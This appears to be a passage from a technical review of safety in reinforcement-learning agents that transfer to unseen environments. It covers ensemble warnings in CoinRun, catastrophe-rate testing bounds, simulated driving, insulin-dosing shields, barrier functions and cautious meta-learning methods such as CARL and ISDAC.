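Kenton and colleagues suspect that the timing of the danger explains the difference from the gridworld. A gridworld agent dies one step after its mistake, which makes the danger *local*. In CoinRun, the agent lands in the lava a few steps after it jumps, and it cannot save itself once it is in the air. A blocker trained on the gridworld's labels would be little help here. It would learn to reject the last actions before the lava, when every available action is fatal, but would have no reason to reject the jump. Kenton and colleagues point out this limitation and did not test a blocker in CoinRun.

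The explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate it. The experiments on the two games also used different learning algorithms, network types and ensemble sizes. Each ensemble used all five trained agents, so there was only one result per method and training set, and a small benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.

The rewards in CoinRun also differed from those in the gridworld. In this version of CoinRun, an agent received 5 for reaching the coin and −5 for falling into lava or running out of time. Suppose an agent comes to a gap that it has a 10% chance of clearing, and that clearing it leads to the coin. Jumping has an expected reward of 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 5 = −4, while standing still until time runs out gives −5. The rewards favor jumping, even though the evaluation treats a timeout as acceptable and a fall as a catastrophe. In the gridworld, where a timeout carries no penalty,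 an agent should take a risk like this only if success is more likely than death. Some of the catastrophes in CoinRun may therefore come from agents taking risks that their rewards encouraged.

### Calling for help

Kenton and colleagues then used the five CoinRun agents to predict catastrophes, so that the agent could ask a person to intervene. Each PPO agent has a *value function*, which estimates the return still to come from the current state. With μ for the mean of the five estimates and σ for their standard deviation, the warning signal is

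$$U = \alpha\mu + \beta\sigma$$

where the designer chooses the weights α and β. The agent calls for help when U exceeds a threshold.

In a made-up example with α = −1 and β = 1, all five agents estimate a value of 1 in one state, so U = −1. In another state, three estimate 4 and two estimate −3.5. The mean is again 1, but σ is about 3.7, so U is about 2.7. The mean alone can't distinguish these states, although two agents predict a disaster in the second.

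To test the signal, Kenton and colleagues ran one episode in each of 1,000 unseen levels and checked whether a high U preceded a catastrophe. Including σ clearly improved predictions one step ahead for agents trained on 10 levels. It helped less for agents trained on 25 levels, perhaps because more training removed some of the uncertainty that σ measures. It also helped less for predictions up to ten steps ahead, which were much harder in general.

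This is a problem for the proposed use because one step before the lava, the character is already falling, and a person with the same controls couldn't save it. The signal was most reliable when it came too late to help in this game. It could still be useful where the person has more powerful options than the agent, such as an emergency brake.

False alarms are also a problem, because catastrophes are rare. Suppose 20 of 10,000 steps come just before a catastrophe, and a detector flags 90% of those steps and 5% of the others. It gives 18 correct warnings and 499 false ones, so only about 3% of its warnings are correct.

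*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) later found another case of late warnings in CoinRun. An agent trained on the standard game played levels where the coin had been moved, and could ask an expert for its next action. It asked when the probability of its most likely action was unusually low compared with training. Asking improved its results even when it did so very rarely, but it tended to ask only after making its mistake, because an agent that confidently pursues the wrong goal shows little uncertainty beforehand.

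*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert, in 19 sets of environments, including CoinRun. The agents trained without the expert and faced different conditions at test time, such as harder levels. To choose the thresholds for handing over control, the researchers simulated the handover in the training environments. An agent trained on only a few environments stood in for the novice, and the fully trained agent stood in for the expert.

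No method was best in more than three of the 19 sets. Asking at random, with a tuned probability, was often competitive with methods that measured the agent's confidence or looked for unfamiliar observations. A network trained with the expert in the test environments did substantially better in 10 of the 19 sets, so better rules for asking exist than the ones current methods find. Danesh and colleagues scored each method by return minus a penalty for asking, so their results don't show how often the help came in time to prevent a catastrophe.

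### Average return against catastrophe rate

A high average return is compatible with many catastrophes. Suppose two agents play in environments where success earns 1, a catastrophe costs 1 and a timeout is worth 0:

| Agent | Success | Catastrophe | Timeout | Average return | Expected catastrophes in 10,000 environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 97% | 1% | 2% | 0.96 | 100 |
| Careful | 90% | 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 10 |

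Training that maximizes return selects the fast agent, even though it causes ten times as many catastrophes. Each catastrophe lowers the return only as much as one success raises it, so the seven extra successes per hundred environments outweigh the extra catastrophes.

A larger penalty is one remedy, but it also makes learning harder. The careful agent outscores the fast agent once the penalty for a catastrophe exceeds about 7.8. With a penalty of 10, the careful agent scores 0.89 and the fast agent scores 0.87. At that penalty, an agent has a negative return if it dies in more than 1 of every 11 episodes that don't time out. Most agents die more often than that early in training, and they may learn to stand still.

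Safe reinforcement learning usually keeps the two quantities separate. A *constrained Markov decision process* gives each step a cost as well as a reward, and the agent must solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[G] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d$$

Here G is the return, C is the total cost of an episode and d is the largest average cost the designer will accept. If each catastrophe has a cost of 1 and d is 0.005, the careful agent meets the limit and the fast one doesn't, whatever their returns. However, training can enforce this limit only in the training environments. An agent that memorizes a safe route through each of them satisfies the constraint but may still walk into lava in a new environment.

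### What a test without catastrophes proves

Testing in new environments is the natural check, but rare catastrophes take many tests to detect. If an agent has a catastrophe in a new environment with probability p, it gets through n independent environments without one with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

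The table applies this formula and shows how often the two agents above would pass each test.

| Environments without a catastrophe | 95% upper bound on p | Chance that the fast agent passes | Chance that the careful agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 13% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.004% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Practically zero | 5% |

An agent that causes no catastrophes in 200 environments could still be as dangerous as the fast agent. Going 1,000 environments without a catastrophe would rule that out, but the rate could still be as high as three per thousand environments, which would be far too high for a household robot. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million environments without a catastrophe.

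The bound also assumes that the test environments are independent draws from the environments the agent will meet in use. Running the agent 200 times in the same level doesn't count as testing 200 levels. The bound doesn't hold if a designer tests many agents and reports the one that passed. If 20 agents each have a true catastrophe rate of 1% and their results are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them gets through 200 environments without a catastrophe.

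### Driving on unseen roads

Studies from 2025 and 2026 support the main finding of 2019, that safe behavior in training doesn't ensure safe behavior in new environments. But they also found that catastrophes in similar environments become much rarer when agents train on thousands of varied ones, and that some newer methods reduce delayed dangers of the kind the CoinRun ensembles failed to handle.

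The best evidence on the effect of the number of training environments comes from simulated driving. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained agents on nine-second traffic scenarios from recordings of real roads. One network controlled every car that was not parked, so it learned by driving among copies of itself (*self-play*). Agents trained on 10,000 or more scenarios performed with no significant difference between those scenarios and unseen ones. In 10,000 unseen scenarios, an average of 0.44% of the cars per scenario collided and 0.31% left the road, compared with 0.38% and 0.26% in the training scenarios.

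These averages understate how dangerous the traffic was. Each scenario can contain many cars, and in about 9% of the unseen scenarios at least one of them crashed, left the road or missed its destination. The averages also include cars that start next to their goals and hardly need to move. Without those cars, the collision rate was 0.5% per nine seconds, or roughly one crash every half hour. The rewards were also lenient. Reaching the goal added 1 and a collision subtracted 0.75, so a car that crashed once and still arrived scored higher than one that stopped safely and never got there.

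Rare situations remained dangerous. Roundabouts, for instance, made up 15% of the scenarios with the highest collision rates. Cornelisse and colleagues also took 13 scenarios that the agents solved perfectly and moved the goals behind the cars, which was very rare in training. Only 53.5% of the cars then reached their goals, and 10% collided.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports how collisions fall as the number of training maps grows. The results below are for agents trained purely by self-play and tested among cars that follow simple driving rules:

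| Training maps | Collisions where the agent was at fault | All collisions | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.8% | 46.6% | 0.296 |
| 100 | 28.9% | 34.6% | 0.577 |
| 1,000 | 5.8% | 10.1% | 0.842 |
| 10,000 | 3.2% | 9.0% | 0.876 |
| 50,000 | 3.8% | 7.6% | 0.893 |

Most of the improvement came between 100 and 1,000 maps. Going from 10,000 to 50,000 maps raised the score and lowered total collisions, but at-fault collisions rose slightly, by about as much as the reported uncertainty. With only 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of recorded human driving cut at-fault collisions from 28.9% to 16.8%, so better data can partly make up for a lack of environments.

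Training longer in the same kind of traffic does not replace training in varied traffic. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), agents trained with a simple reward almost never caused collisions among cars that drove like those in training. They were less safe among cars that followed simple rules, and training for up to 100 billion steps did not close the gap. According to the paper, an earlier system, GigaFlow, solved this problem by varying the rewards during training, so that the agent met drivers with many different habits.

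### Safety limits for unseen patients

Driving agents that train on thousands of scenarios are a favorable case. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, studied the opposite case, in which an agent learns to recommend insulin and meals from a single simulated patient. This is harder than zero-shot meta-reinforcement learning, which uses several training environments. They tested eight algorithms designed to satisfy safety constraints, across three kinds of diabetes treatment and three age groups, on nine unseen patients in each group. Patients differed in hidden traits such as sensitivity to insulin.

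The targets were to keep blood glucose in the healthy range more than 80% of the time and to keep a clinical risk index below 5. Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on average for the training patients. None of the seven met either target for the unseen patients, whose time in range was 8 to 13 percentage points lower. The eighth, PCPO, did slightly better with unseen patients, but it kept glucose in range less than 40% of the time in both groups. These measures describe average control and general risk, so they don't show how many patients would have had a medical emergency.

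Insulin doses that each seem reasonable can also add up and push glucose too low hours later, when the mistake is hard to undo. Kwon and colleagues therefore built a *shield* that predicts further ahead than a one-step blocker. A network forecasts the patient's glucose for up to two hours for every pairing of one of the agent's preferred doses with a possible meal. The shield makes a dose much less probable if the forecast drops below 80 mg/dL, which leaves a margin of 10 above the clinical limit of 70.

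The margin guarantees that if the network overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL in at most 5% of forecasts, an action the shield approves keeps glucose at 70 mg/dL or above with at least 95% probability over the forecast period. The guarantee depends on how accurate the forecasts are for the new patient, and an unannounced meal or acute stress could make them wrong.

The shield raised time in range by about 14 percentage points for the best-performing algorithms in patients with type 2 diabetes and an insulin pump. It was less reliable for type 2 patients without pumps, whose glucose became more variable under three of the eight algorithms. It did almost nothing for PCPO, because the shield can only choose among actions the agent was already likely to take. A simpler shield with fixed rules often made matters worse because it responded to high glucose with large insulin doses, which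 caused low glucose, and then recommended food, which raised glucose again.

The predictive shield uses recorded measurements to adjust its forecasts to each patient, but the policy doesn't change and no part of the system learns from rewards. The shield is good evidence that forecasts can help with delayed dangers, but it needs data about each patient, and the CoinRun agents had no comparable data about new levels.

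### Making uncertainty costly during training

*SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) uses disagreement earlier, during training. Its agents train in simulators with randomized physics and must then satisfy a safety constraint on a real robot without practicing on it. Ordinary domain randomization can fail here because it limits the average safety cost across the simulators, and the cost on the real robot may be higher than that average.

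SPiDR adds a penalty to the cost of each action. It runs the same action in several simulators with different physics and measures how much their predicted next states vary:

$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a)$$

Here c is the ordinary cost, v is the sum of the variances of the predictions, and λ sets how cautious the agent should be. Suppose four simulators predict that a car turning slowly will slide 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.1 meters, which gives a variance of 0.0025. If they predict 2.0, 2.4, 2.8 and 3.2 meters for a fast turn, the variance is 0.2, and the fast turn uses up 80 times as much of the agent's safety budget. The agent learns during training to avoid such turns, so it doesn't later have to recognize the danger in time.

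On a real remote-controlled car and a four-legged robot, SPiDR stayed within the cost limit. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization met the limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on the real machines. SPiDR's caution reduced performance only a little in these tests, and the car did better with SPiDR because the less cautious policy often overshot its target.

In SPiDR, As and colleagues prove that the real cost stays within the limit if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the simulators' errors. Nobody can check this condition without data from the real machine, and a limit on average cost still permits an occasional catastrophe. As with an ensemble of agents, disagreement among the simulators can also miss an error they all share, such as giving every simulated car good tires. SPiDR did cope with one such error in a simulated race. The training simulator left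 out some of the effects present in the test, and SPiDR was the only method compared that stayed within the limit.

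## Whether a fixed or an adapting agent is easier to make safe

Zero-shot transfer may be harder to make safe than transfer with adaptation, because a zero-shot agent can't use test rewards to correct its errors and has no trial period in which to discover dangers missing from training. SPiDR's agents, for example, stop learning once they control the real machine, so they can repeatedly run into a danger that the simulators left out.

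An agent that adapts has to gather information, and it can cause harm while doing so, especially if its training included free exploration episodes. It also starts with no more experience of the new environment than a zero-shot agent has. If the first sign of a danger is an irreversible accident, the agent learns about it too late. Kirk and colleagues add that a designer can verify a fixed policy once but has to check an updated policy again.

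### When learning from accidents helps

Which side is right depends largely on what the accidents are like. Suppose a robot makes 100 trips across each customer's home. It can choose among three quick routes and a slow one that is always safe. Each quick route has a 10% chance of hiding a slippery patch, where the robot falls every time. Compare three robots:

- The *fixed* robot starts every trip on the same quick route.
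- The *careful learner* also starts there, but switches to the slow route for good after any trouble.
- The *explorer* tries each quick route once to find the fastest, then avoids any that caused trouble.

| Kind of accident | Measure | Fixed | Careful learner | Explorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls do little harm | Average falls per home | 10 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| The first fall destroys the robot | Homes where the robot is lost | 10% | 10% | 27% |
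| The same, but a wobble gives warning of 90% of falls | Homes where the robot is lost | 10% | 1% | 3% |
| The same without a wobble, but a person catches the robot on its first three trips | Homes where the robot is lost | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The careful learner falls a hundred times less often than the fixed robot when errors are reversible. If the first fall is fatal and comes without warning, the careful learner is no safer than the fixed robot, and the explorer is almost three times as likely to fall because it risks a fall three times instead of once.

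Learning is an advantage again when there is a warning. All three robots turn back when they detect a wobble, but the fixed robot doesn't remember it on the next trip. In a home with a slippery patch on its route, the fixed robot would have to detect the wobble 100 times in a row, which is very unlikely, while the careful learner needs to detect it only once.

A supervised trial period also helps the robots that learn, provided the person can step in before any harm is done. The person could make the fixed robot equally safe by keeping it out of any home where it falls, but then the person is learning from the falls in place of the robot. The designer could also have made the fixed robot take the slow route everywhere. It would never fall, but it would waste time in the 90% of homes where its quick route is safe.

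### Checking a policy that changes

Repeated checks can require many test environments. Showing with 95% confidence that a policy's catastrophe rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 new environments without a catastrophe. If the agent then goes through ten versions, and the designer wants 95% confidence in all ten together, each version needs about 5,300 environments, or 53,000 in total. Agents in different homes will also learn different things, so checking one agent provides little evidence about another. Ideally, each check would use environments that resemble that agent's home, but a suitable simulator may not exist.

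The need to verify an agent again after it adapts is a weaker objection to an agent such as RL², which adapts through memory while its weights stay fixed. The designer can test the whole learning process at once by running complete trials in 3,000 environments and counting a catastrophe in any episode as a failure. The same test works for a method like MAML if it follows a fixed update rule and then stops updating. The tests have to supply the kind of rewards the agent will receive in use, and they cover only trials of the length tested, so ten-episode trials leave an eleventh episode unchecked. The objection is therefore strongest against agents that keep updating indefinitely.

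### Guarantees from the training environments

A designer can sometimes get a guarantee for a fixed policy without setting aside any environments for testing. In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018) consider a drone that has flown through a thousand obstacle courses and ask how likely it is to get through a new one. They answer with PAC-Bayes theory, which was already used to bound classifiers' errors on new data.

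The theory applies to a probability distribution over policies. Before seeing the training environments, the designer chooses a starting distribution, P₀. Training turns it into another distribution, P, and the robot draws a policy from P for each run. Each run has a cost between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a crash and 0 for a safe flight. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of N training environments,

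$$C_{\text{test}}(P) \;\le\; C_{\text{train}}(P) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

The two C terms are average costs. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far training has moved the distribution away from P₀. For example, if P₀ gives equal probability to 148 policies and training settles on one of them, the KL term is ln 148, or about 5. Fitting a policy closely to the details of its training environments usually moves the distribution further, which weakens the guarantee. Majumdar and colleagues train the robot by making the whole right-hand side small, which discourages memorizing those details.

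With KL = 5 and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 0.078 for 1,000 environments and 0.026 for 10,000. If the robot crashed in 2% of its runs in 1,000 training environments, its crash rate in new ones would be at most 9.8%.

Majumdar and colleagues trained a simulated ground robot in 1,000 environments and guaranteed that it would avoid collisions in at least 87.9% of new ones on average. For a robot arm trained on 2,000 objects, they guaranteed a success rate of at least 70.6% in grasping new ones. They guaranteed a success rate of at least 88.6% for a small drone, which succeeded in 18 of 20 real flights through unseen obstacle courses. That fits the guarantee, but 20 flights are too few to test it closely.

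These guarantees are impressive for so few environments, but they are far too weak for a dangerous machine. The drone's guarantee still allows a crash in about one in nine environments. With KL = 5 and no crashes in training, lowering the limit on the crash rate to 0.1% would take about 8.3 million environments under the same formula.

The square root makes the bound looser than necessary when crashes are rare. A sharper form of the same theory limits the divergence between the training cost and the test cost. With no crashes in training, it becomes

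$$C_{\text{test}}(P) \;\le\; 1 - e^{-c}, \qquad c = \frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{N}$$

For 1,000 environments, this lowers the limit from 7.8% to 1.2%, and about 13,400 environments are enough to lower it to 0.1%. A separate test would need only about 3,000, but those environments couldn't also be used for training.

### When new environments come from another distribution

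The proof assumes that the training and test environments are drawn independently from the same distribution. The designer doesn't need to know that distribution, which is convenient but makes it easy to overlook a change in it.

Suppose a drone always crashes into glass doors and never crashes otherwise. If 1% of buildings have glass doors, both in training and in use, its average crash rate is 1%. If the company then sells the drone to offices, 30% of which have glass doors, the rate rises to 30%. The 1% figure was correct for the original mix of buildings, but it doesn't apply to the offices. A larger N wouldn't help, because adding more buildings from the original mix would only make the estimate of the old crash rate more precise.

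When costs lie between 0 and 1, the average cost can rise by at most the *total variation distance* between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of environments. If nothing else about the buildings changes, this distance is 0.29, exactly the rise in the crash rate. A designer who knew the distance was at most 0.05 could add 0.05 to the bound and keep a valid guarantee. Usually, though, nobody knows the distance until the agent has been in use for a while. Majumdar and colleagues also extend their method to cover test environments drawn from a different distribution, but a designer still has to decide what kinds of change to prepare for.

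An adapting agent has this problem too. It might learn to recognize glass doors after a crash, if the crash doesn't destroy it. But its learning procedure also comes from the training environments and can fail outside them, as it did for the two-legged walkers whose goal changed.

### Barrier functions and the knowledge they need

A fixed controller can have a much stronger guarantee if its designer knows how the machine moves and where the dangers are. A *control barrier function*, h, is positive where the machine is safe, zero at the edge of the safe region and negative outside it. For a robot near a wall, h can be the distance to the wall. If the robot controls its speed directly, the controller must satisfy

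$$\frac{dh}{dt} \;\ge\; -\alpha h$$

where α is a positive constant. The robot may approach the wall, but it has to slow down as it gets closer. With α = 0.5, it may approach at up to 2 meters per second from 4 meters away, and at up to 0.5 from 1 meter away. The distance can then shrink no faster than h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

An ordinary controller first proposes an action without regard to safety. A small optimization program then finds the closest action that satisfies the inequality. If the proposed action is already safe, the program leaves it unchanged.

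A low α makes the robot brake early and take wide detours, while a high α lets it pass close to obstacles. For more complicated machines, a setting that works well in one environment may be inefficient or unsafe in another. In *Learning Differentiable Safety-Critical Control using Control Barrier Functions*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2022) therefore train a neural network to choose the settings for each environment. The network receives a description of the environment, such as the center and radius of an obstacle, and the machine's starting state. After training, the controller works in new environments without adapting.

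The network can't output unsafe settings, because the last step of its calculation raises any value that is too low. For example, a cart that starts 10 meters from a wall and moves toward it at 5 meters per second needs a first constant of at least 0.5, or it would break the rule from the start. A badly trained network could still send the cart on a wasteful path, but under the assumptions of the theorem it couldn't make the cart hit the wall. The safety guarantee therefore doesn't depend on how well the network generalizes.

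However, the theorem assumes that the designer has correct equations for the machine's motion and a valid barrier function, and that the controller receives accurate information about the obstacles. The controller can't account for a pedestrian whom the camera misses. The basic theory also assumes no limit on how hard the machine can brake, which is false for a car on unexpected ice. Ma and colleagues tested the method on simple simulated systems moving in two dimensions, where they could meet all of these conditions.

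Barrier functions show that zero-shot transfer is not always harder to make safe than adaptation. When enough is known about the system to build one, the controller is safe from its first step and does not have to learn from accidents. In meta-reinforcement learning terms, however, this controller has been told its context, and safety is harder when the dangerous part of the context is hidden.

### CARL: adapting cautiously

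An agent that has to learn about a hidden danger after entering a new environment should presumably be most careful at the beginning. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung et al., 2020) compares this to driving an unfamiliar rental car. An experienced driver goes slowly and takes wide turns until she knows how the car responds.

Their method, CARL, trains in simulated environments where catastrophes do no real harm. An ensemble of networks learns to predict the results of actions, and the hidden physics changes between episodes. Because the agent isn't told which version it is in, the ensemble learns the range of results that an action could have. In a new environment, CARL works as follows:

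1. It generates many possible sequences of actions and uses the ensemble to predict a range of outcomes for each.
2. It scores each sequence with a penalty for risk.
3. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, then plans again from the new state.
4. It adds what happened to its data and continues to train the ensemble.

As the ensemble learns about the new environment, its predictions become more precise, so the agent can afford to be less cautious.

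One of the two versions of the penalty ignores the better half of the predicted outcomes. Suppose cutting a corner has four equally likely predicted rewards, 10, 10, 10 and −10, while a wide turn always earns 4. Cutting the corner has the higher average, 5 against 4, but the average of its worse half is 0, so CARL takes the wide turn.

The other version uses labels from training that mark which states are catastrophic. It scores a sequence of actions A as

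$$R(A) - \lambda\, g(A)$$

where R(A) is the average predicted reward, λ sets the degree of caution, and g(A) is the predicted risk of catastrophe. At each step, the risk is the share of networks that consider a catastrophe likely, and g(A) adds up these shares over the sequence. If two of five networks predict that cutting the corner will put the car on the curb at one step, g is 0.4. With λ = 100, a reward of 100 for cutting the corner falls to 60, below a safe turn worth 80.

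Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on four simulated problems. The version that penalizes catastrophic states worked better overall, and the last column describes that version on the hardest test.

| Problem | Training | Hardest test | Catastrophes while adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Pole lengths 0.4–0.8 | Length 2.5 | Nearly every episode with all methods, but later in the episode with CARL |
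| Turning a corner in a car | Car widths 0.05–0.1 | Width 0.2 | Nearly every episode with the other methods, clearly fewer with CARL |
| Running with a disabled joint | Other joints disabled | Front foot disabled | Fewest with CARL |
| Rotating two balls in a robot hand | Ball sizes 0.026–0.027 | Size 0.029 | Fewest drops with CARL |

The most useful comparison is with an agent that trained and adapted in the same way as CARL but chose actions by their average predicted reward. It had more catastrophes than CARL on the car and hand problems, and the difference on the car problem grew as the test cars became wider. Adaptation alone was therefore not enough to make an agent safe. MAML did even worse, with a catastrophe in nearly every pole-balancing episode, even when the pole's length was inside the training range and despite 1,500 times as many training episodes as CARL.

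CARL drove the car more slowly and took wider turns, sometimes swinging out very far and backing up before finishing. It was the only method that could get the widest car around the corner. Its collisions also became rarer over ten episodes, which is evidence that adaptation made it safer. But on several problems CARL was already ahead in the first episode, before it could have learned much about the new environment. Part of its advantage must therefore come from caution it gained in training, which a zero-shot agent could also have. Zhang and colleagues didn't test an agent with the same caution and no further learning, which would have shown how large that part is.

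On the longest poles, caution delayed the fall, but ten episodes weren't enough for the agent to learn to prevent it. Ma and colleagues therefore say this kind of method provides relative safety but no guarantee. The version that looked only at low rewards dropped the balls more often than the agent without any caution, so the labels for catastrophic states seem to matter.

### Choosing a level of robustness at test time

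CARL's designer has to choose how cautious the agent should be. In *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Ajay, Gupta and colleagues leave a similar choice until the agent reaches its new environments. They begin by observing that an adaptive agent often explores only where its training goals were. A robot that learned to search for goals close to its starting point may never find one slightly farther away, however many episodes it gets.

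DiAMetR trains several adaptive agents, each prepared for a different amount of change in the distribution of environments. For each agent, an adversary shifts the training distribution toward the environments where that agent adapts worst, but only within a set distance of the original. This limit is zero for the first agent and grows from one agent to the next. An agent prepared for large changes searches widely and so adapts slowly, while one prepared for small changes adapts quickly but may never find the goal.

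At test time, DiAMetR chooses among the agents as in a bandit problem. It runs one agent for a whole trial, records the return and gradually favors the agents with better results. After 250 trials, it matched or outperformed RL² and two other adaptive methods on simulated navigation and manipulation problems, even though those methods could use the same 250 trials for further training. Its advantage grew as the test environments differed more from the training ones.

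This protects performance well but doesn't protect against catastrophes. Ajay and colleagues point out that their robust agents explore more broadly and do not act more conservatively, so in a dangerous environment the most robust agent might take the most risks. Selection also takes many trials. If each trial carried a 1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 250 trials would be about 92%. And because DiAMetR selects agents by return alone, it could choose one that gets high returns but occasionally does serious damage.

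### Safety limits during adaptation

*Safe meta-reinforcement learning* tries to prevent this by giving the adaptive agent a safety constraint as well as a reward. In *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) argue that the usual constraint on average cost is too weak, because an agent can satisfy it and still enter dangerous states. Their method, ISDAC, estimates the probability that the agent will stay out of danger indefinitely.

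This probability depends on what the agent believes about its environment as well as on its physical state. Suppose walking fast is safe with probability 0.99 on a dry floor and 0.3 on a slippery one. If the agent estimates a 0.2 probability that the floor is slippery, its chance of staying safe is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.3, or about 85%. After many firm steps have lowered that estimate to 0.01, its chance of staying safe is about 98%. An agent that requires at least 95% would walk slowly at first and speed up later.

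Let s stand for the physical state together with the belief. The safety value of an action u is

$$Q(s,u) = g(s)\;\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]$$

where g(s) is 1 if the current state is safe and 0 if it isn't, s′ is the next state and updated belief, and V is the safety value of the best action available there. Because the calculation looks beyond the next step, a jump that is certain to end in lava has a value of 0 at takeoff, unlike in a one-step blocker.

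ISDAC learns an approximation of this value and trains one policy to earn rewards and another to stay safe. If the first policy proposes an action whose safety value is too low, the second policy chooses the action instead. The weights stay fixed at test time, and an encoder updates the belief from observations, rewards and safety readings.

In tests with a simulated cheetah, ISDAC almost never broke a speed limit. An ordinary adaptive method broke it often, and a version of that method with a limit on average cost fell in between. In one test, the target speed ranged from 0 to 3 and the limit was 1.5, so ISDAC had to give up reward on about half the targets.

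The speed limit and the cheetah's physics were the same in every environment of each test. Only the target speed or the direction changed, so the agent didn't need to identify its environment to know which actions were safe. The experiments therefore don't test what makes ISDAC interesting, the idea that safety can depend on the agent's belief. The theory also assumes exact beliefs, while the practical method uses a learned approximation. Each result comes from only three training runs.

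Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, do give a guarantee that covers the period of adaptation, although it is the weaker kind that limits average cost. During training in a simulator, their algorithm builds a collection of environments that covers most of the distribution. It finds a nearly optimal policy for each, plus a single policy that satisfies the constraint in all of them with some margin. In a new environment, it then does the following:

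1. It starts with the safe policy alone.
2. It picks the candidate policy with the highest predicted return and uses it in a small share of episodes, with the safe policy in the rest.
3. It compares the average return and cost of this mixture with the values predicted from training. If they differ by too much, it discards the candidate and returns to step 1.
4. If they continue to agree, it gradually gives the candidate a larger share.

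The candidate's first share of the episodes is small enough to keep the mixture safe even if the candidate is terrible. Suppose the safe policy stays within the limit by a margin of 2, and the worst possible candidate would exceed it by 10. Ignoring estimation errors, the algorithm gives the candidate 2/22 of the episodes, or about 9%. The average margin is then at least 0.91 × 2 − 0.09 × 10, or about 0.9, so the mixture satisfies the constraint.

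With high probability, every mixture the algorithm uses stays within the limit, and the agent ends up with a nearly optimal policy. Ni and Kamgarpour also prove that no algorithm can achieve this with substantially fewer samples in the worst case. The number of samples the algorithm needs depends on how varied the environments are, so training helps little when they are spread evenly over many dimensions.

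The guarantee applies only to the average over episodes. In the example, the robot follows the untested candidate for the whole of 9% of its episodes, and any one of them could contain a catastrophe. In the published experiment, on a 7×7 grid, entering an unsafe area carried a penalty of 10, and the expected total penalty was limited to 1.5. Ignoring the discount on later penalties, this allows an entry in 15% of episodes. That rate may be acceptable when the harm is wear on a motor, but not when it is a collision with a person.

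The algorithm's safety also comes from a policy that works zero-shot. On the grid, all the methods compared began with the same safe policy and stayed within the limit. The new algorithm lost about half as much reward as the best of the others while it learned. An agent that kept the safe policy would also have stayed within the limit, so adaptation improved reward but not safety.

This works only if one policy is safe in every environment the agent might meet, and if new environments come from the training distribution. Ni and Kamgarpour leave changes in the distribution to future work. Their safe policy must also choose actions from the current state alone, which excludes a zero-shot robot with memory. Such a robot could test each floor with a few slow steps and stay safe in environments where no useful policy without memory would be safe.
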